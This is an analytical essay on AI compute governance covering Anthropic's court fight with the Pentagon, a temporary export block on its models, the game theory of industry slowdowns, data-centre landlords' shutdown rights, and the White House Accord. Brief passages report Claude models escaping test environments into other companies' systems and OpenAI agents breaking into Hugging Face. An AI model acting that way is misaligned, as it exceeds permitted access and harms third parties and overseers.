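Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, a judge suspended the ban in March and ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In Washington, an appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation under the second law, and on 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

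The courts differed over what Anthropic might do to its own models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Anthropic could still build something unwanted into the next version, but the California judge said many of the Pentagon's software suppliers could do the same. The majority of the court in Washington thought the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic would do so.

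On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and it was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not many to base a forecast on.

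Anthropic told the California court that the full ban could cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The damage was small compared with Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, but it might have been much greater if the California judge had not suspended the broad ban. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers may still delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

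Contractors had to pay to rework their products, and the Pentagon had to replace a model that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. That took about three and a half months, so a buyer that expects to change models in a few weeks should test whether it can.

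### The models that disappeared for 19 days

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement also applied to giving any foreign person access to the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

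Anthropic disabled both models the same day. A company that doesn't know every user's nationality must switch a model off for everyone to be sure of obeying such an order. The government did not publish the letter, but its stated concern was jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

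Commerce first allowed Anthropic to release the models to some trusted partners, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic will cooperate with the government on an AI protocol, and that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

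Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). A lab therefore can't count on a slow process in Washington for time to prepare.

Anthropic and its customers bore most of the immediate losses. Suppose a lab earns 10 a day from a model and pays a cloud company 5 a day for the machines. A government blocks the model for 19 days, and the lab keeps 6 of the 10 a day by moving customers to its older models. The lab loses 76 in revenue, while the cloud company still collects 95 in rent. The lab could ask for a clause that suspends its minimum payment during a government ban, but the cloud company would probably charge for it, because its own lenders would still expect repayment.

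The cloud companies had reasons to want the models back. They sell Claude to their own customers, and Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic. Mayer Brown says the order also left cloud companies unsure of the rules, since Commerce had treated access to a model as something it could control. But Google could also win customers for Gemini while Anthropic's best models were unavailable, so its interests matched Anthropic's less closely than Amazon's did.

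### Dependence across borders

Customers outside the United States can lose access because of decisions they have no say in. In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu separate three levels of control over compute: where the data centre stands, who operates it, and who made the accelerators. Only 32 countries host data centres suited to advanced AI work, and American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI, according to a summary of their research in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

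A country's data centres may have foreign operators. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and estimated that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment.

In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner nearly half owned by the Russian company Rosneft, days after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara said that no Indian or American law required this and went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft soon restored the services. The case involved office software, but an operator could cut off rented compute in the same way. A buyer listing the governments that might interfere with its supply should include more than the operator's own, since Microsoft, an American company, was following European rules in India.

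Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, depends on the United States for both its chips and its operators. The Emirati company G42 is building it, but OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate it with Nvidia chips. In return for access to American chips, the Emirates promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. Those chips would use only a small part of the planned gigawatt.

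Approving chips in batches gives the United States bargaining power like that in a hold-up problem. Once G42 has paid for a data centre, it needs the next batch of chips to fill the building, and the United States can ask for stricter terms. The United States has some reason for restraint, because other countries might buy Chinese chips if they saw it treat the Emirates badly.

In China, the conflict is between the government and the country's own companies. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Several of them had planned to buy tens of thousands. The newspaper had earlier reported that officials encouraged the lab DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, and that its new model was delayed because it failed to train the model on them and went back to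 Nvidia's. In November Reuters reported that China had banned foreign AI chips from new data centres that received state money.

Beijing wants customers for its own chip industry, but the companies that buy its worse chips bear the cost. Suppose using a Chinese chip costs a company 10 more a year than using Nvidia's, and each one sold is worth 15 to China because the chip maker learns from it. Beijing wants the company to switch, but the company won't switch willingly unless Beijing pays it at least 10. Some local governments have covered part of this cost by cutting electricity prices by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips.

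This pressure may also explain why Nvidia's 2026 licences for China attracted little interest, since companies may have learned not to order what officials disapprove of. Companies could avoid the problem by renting Nvidia's chips abroad, but the American rule of November 2026 made that harder too.

### Weighing the remedies

A buyer can use several providers, own its data centres at home, or keep spare capacity. Each protects against different orders.

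| Remedy | Building closed | Operator told to stop | Chip exports blocked | Model withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several providers | Helps if the sites are in different countries | Helps if the operators are too | Helps only if their chips come from different countries | Helps if the models do too |
| Local ownership | No protection from the home government | Helps | Helps only while existing chips last | Helps only if the model is local |
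| Spare capacity | Helps if it is elsewhere | Helps if someone else runs it | Helps for a few years | Doesn't help |

Suppose each of two providers has a 5% chance of being blocked in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is only 0.25%. But if both are American and the danger is an order from Washington that covers both, the chance of losing both stays close to 5%. Anthropic's three large cloud suppliers are all American, so using all three protects it much better from a dispute with one supplier than from a dispute with its own government. Using chips from several makers also means paying engineers to adapt the software. The Pentagon doesn't fear an American export ban, so several American providers are a sensible choice for it. It now says it will not be "single-threaded to one AI provider".

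Local ownership protects a country from a foreign operator that switches off its service, but the owner still has to buy chips. Suppose a country owns 1,000 foreign-made accelerators of evenly spread ages, and each lasts five years. It has to replace 200 a year. If the exporting country stops sales, the owner will have 800 left after one year, 400 after three and none after five. Before then, its remaining machines would fall behind newer ones abroad.

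The owner may also need foreign help to run the chips it already has. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) warns that a government may think it controls a system that still depends on a vendor's digital keys, proprietary management software or data centres abroad. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereignty by whether local staff can observe the system, make decisions and carry them out. One way to test this is to disconnect a site from its foreign suppliers for a week and see what stops working.

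China has gone furthest towards making its own accelerators, but its chip makers still need advanced equipment and memory that foreign governments can withhold. Few other countries could get that far, so for most of them local ownership is worth paying for mainly if they fear the operator more than the chip exporter.

Spare capacity gives a buyer time to find another supplier. Chips left in a warehouse lose value, so it is cheaper to rent them out on terms that let the owner take them back at once. In the earlier example, a unit cost 60 a year to own and could earn 30 from other users, so keeping it in reserve while renting it out would cost a net 30 a year. If being without the unit in a crisis would cost 300, the reserve is worth having when the chance of needing it is above 10% a year. A hospital or an army might keep a reserve even if the chance were much smaller, because a failure would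 do it more harm.

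## Getting competing owners to accept common limits

A government order can stop a lab whether or not the lab agrees. Voluntary limits are harder to get, because a lab that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors that don't. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, saying that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research.

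Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does.

### The slowdown game

Suppose two labs each earn 10 a month if both slow down. A lab that continues at full speed gains 4 from having a better model, but the added risk of a serious accident costs each lab 3 on average. In each cell, the first number is lab A's result and the second is lab B's.

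| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 10, 10 | 7, 11 |
| A continues | 11, 7 | 8, 8 |

If B slows down, A earns 11 by continuing and 10 by slowing. If B continues, A earns 8 by continuing and 7 by slowing. A therefore continues whatever B does, and B reasons the same way, so they earn 8 each instead of the 10 each they would earn if both slowed down.

A single company that owned both labs would slow both down, because continuing with either would bring it a gain of 4 and a loss of 6. More owners make the problem worse. With four separately owned labs, each still comes out 1 ahead by continuing, but the other three lose 9 in total. If all four continue, each ends up with 2.

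An agreement can work if the labs can check one another. Suppose two labs agree to slow down for a year, and either will go back to full speed as soon as it catches the other cheating. A lab that keeps the agreement earns 120 over the year. One that cheats and gets caught after a month earns 11 in the first month and 8 in each of the other 11, or 99 in total. A lab comes out ahead by cheating only if it stays hidden for more than eight months. A fixed end date weakens the agreement, because nobody can punish a lab that cheats in the last month.

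Agreements among more labs are also more likely to be broken. If each lab has a 90% chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply is 81% with two labs but only 53% with six.

Some ways of checking already exist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Cloud companies' records could also show how much compute a lab uses for training. In *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic has shared relative figures for its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. He thinks these figures, used with other measures, could help track the labs' pace. A sudden improvement might reveal a large training run, but a lab could leave its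 best model out of the figures unless someone with inside access was checking.

The labs may also need legal permission. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law limits when rivals can agree to hold back their products.

### Paying rent during a pause

Take-or-pay contracts make slowing down less attractive, because a lab that slows down still owes the full rent. Suppose a lab in the game could save 2 a month in rent by slowing down. Slowing down would then earn it more than continuing whatever the other lab did, 12 against 11 if the other lab also slowed down and 9 against 8 if the other lab continued. Under a take-or-pay contract, the lab saves no rent by slowing down, so the original table still applies.

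A lab can get some of that money back by using its training chips to serve customers. Amodei notes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a model can also run it. If the chips earned an extra 2 a month this way, the lab would again do better by slowing down. They could plausibly earn that much in a shortage, when customers are waiting, but might earn nothing in a glut. A general slowdown could also reduce the earnings, since all the labs would offer more capacity at once. If the extra fell to 1, a lab would earn 11 when both slowed down, no more than if it continued alone.

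A long pause is riskier for a lab than a short one, because its models age while its payments continue. Anthropic's committed payments for the year after September 2026 slightly exceed its annualised third-quarter revenue, so if a pause stopped its revenue from growing, it would have to pay its staff from its cash reserves. If every lab paused, Anthropic's customers would at least have fewer new models to switch to.

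A slowdown would hurt some owners of compute more than others. A cloud company with take-or-pay contracts would still collect its rent during a short pause, but a chip maker depends on new orders, which a long slowdown would reduce. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported Amodei's call for a slower pace in September, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Their positions fit these interests, although Huang may have had other reasons, and a lab that publicly supports a slowdown gives up very little until it has to act.

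### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

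In the game, no lab slows down alone. Anthropic did, perhaps because its real costs and benefits differed from those in the table. Better security protects Anthropic's own property as well as the public. Its research continued, and it was so short of compute that it could probably use the chips for something else. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that responsible practices attract staff and put pressure on competitors to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice.

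OpenAI also paused training on its own for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kahn, 2026). The break-in probably made continuing look more dangerous to OpenAI itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that such temporary changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions.

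Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers that estimate probably slightly too low. The estimate is so small because Anthropic is delaying only one training run and continuing its other research.

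Both could be right, since Amodei is describing how the delay affects Anthropic's place in the race, while Lifland is describing how much later dangerous AI will arrive. A pause could therefore noticeably hurt a lab commercially while giving society very little extra time. Anthropic can still use the six weeks to improve its security, a benefit that the AI Futures Project's figure doesn't measure.

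Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect on the arrival of superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people.

| Measure | Lifland's estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
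|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days in Lifland's estimate) | About 2 months for AI research; 3.5–5 months for white-collar work | 126 days for superintelligence |

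Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that the model is right. Lifland also describes his figures for the longer wait as highly uncertain. During a waiting period, researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The wait still has a larger effect than delaying one training run, because it applies again to every new AI model.

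Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his proposals so far wouldn't provide that much time. Lifland thinks making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it probably needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate one. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, but considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to build powerful AI safely.

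### Should a landlord be able to stop a tenant?

A data-centre owner can switch off a tenant's machines without any agreement among the labs. In May 2026 Elon Musk claimed the right to do this at Colossus if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. He did not say how much harm would count, and it is unconfirmed whether the contract contains such a right.

The lack of a threshold matters because smaller incidents do happen. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other companies' systems without authorisation. Musk's wording doesn't settle whether a similar case at Colossus would let SpaceX take back its machines.

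Suppose a project could cause 1,000 of harm, and stopping it would cost the tenant and the landlord a combined 100, of which 20 is the landlord's lost rent. The landlord would suffer 5% of the harm, or 50. The table shows how likely the harm has to be before each decision-maker would stop the project.

| Who decides | What it takes into account | Stops the project if the chance of danger is |
|---|---|---|
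| Independent evaluator | All of the harm and both companies' costs | Above 10% |
| Landlord that isn't a rival | Its own share of the harm and its lost rent | Above 40% |
| Landlord that would win 40 of the tenant's business | The same, plus the extra business | Anything, even zero |

A landlord that doesn't compete with its tenant waits too long to stop a dangerous project, while one that would win enough of the tenant's business has a reason to stop even a harmless project. SpaceX could be either kind of landlord, depending on how popular its Grok models become.

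A contract could let a named evaluator decide whether to stop a project, using a list of events such as a model breaking into outside systems. An evaluator with access to the lab would know much more than the landlord about what the model had done. But the landlord can act within minutes, so the contract might let it suspend the tenant for perhaps 48 hours while the evaluator investigates. To discourage misuse, the contract could require the landlord to compensate the tenant for a false alarm. In the example, a payment of about 28 would make the rival landlord stop the project only when the chance of danger was above 10%, which is also the evaluator's threshold.

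This assumes the evaluator can recognise a false alarm. Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous training through a well-defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports that power, but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because the science of assessing AI risks is still weak. An independent evaluator would have the same difficulty, but it would not gain a competitor's customers by making the wrong judgement.

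### Several places to stop a project

People who favour divided ownership see it as a check on power. If a lab needs a chip maker, a data-centre owner and a cloud operator, any one of them can refuse to help with a dangerous project. Critics answer that a refusal only moves the work to another supplier.

Whether having several suppliers makes a dangerous project more likely to be stopped depends on whether the lab needs all of them or only one. Suppose each of three companies has a 20% chance of refusing the project, independently of the others. If the lab needs all three, the chance that at least one refuses and stops the project is about 49%. If the three are competing cloud companies and the lab needs only one, the project is stopped only if all three refuse, and the chance of that is 0.8%.

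Divided ownership is therefore a stronger check between stages of the supply chain than between competitors at the same stage. It is strongest where buyers have hardly any alternatives, as with ASML's most advanced lithography machines or TSMC's leading-edge factories. Those companies can refuse future orders, but they are too far up the supply chain to know what a particular chip will do or to switch it off once it is running.

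Cloud companies are closer to the work but easier to replace, at least when others have spare machines. In a shortage, a cloud company's refusal could delay a lab's project for months, though the lab might stop serving some customers and use those machines instead. Customers can also move their work after a lab refuses, as the Pentagon did when it took most of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models within months of their dispute.

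The power to refuse can also stop useful projects. If each of three necessary suppliers has a 5% chance of blocking a harmless project for commercial or political reasons, there is about a 14% chance that at least one will. Some labs also have few outsiders who could stop them. Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, and SpaceX owns both Colossus and the lab that makes Grok. Musk could therefore switch off Anthropic's machines at Colossus, but no outside data-centre owner could switch off his own lab's machines there.

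### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The two-page document asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino describes:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
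- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the others

The Accord creates no new legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The four layers apply to models, so they place no obligations on Nvidia as a chip seller or on Google and SpaceX as landlords. Two of the three largest cloud companies, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign the Accord. It also sets no limit on the pace of development, so it doesn't change what a lab gains by continuing. Its auditors could, however, help check compliance if the companies later agreed on a limit.

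The White House published the first deadlines on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company should do | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team | Whether the company says it has one |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company publishes it |
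| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | Whether the plan is public and specific |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place | Very little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a board committee review compliance | Whether the committee met, if the company says so |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor that had not yet examined any models. The board review is only an aim, so a company could miss it without breaking its promise. As with audits of cloud companies, an auditor that the lab chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

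### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. These promises mainly concern labs and their models. A cloud company could report an incident it noticed on its machines, but a chip maker would have less to report.

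Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Accord and the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed only the Accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. The United States and China, where most of the leading labs are based, did not sign the Paris Call.

Outsiders could check whether a lab had published the results of an outside test, but the words "where appropriate" let the lab argue that a particular model didn't need one. A lab's failure to send an incident alert would be harder to notice, because outsiders would have to learn about the incident in some other way. The lab's suppliers are the companies most likely to know, and they may lose a customer by reporting it.
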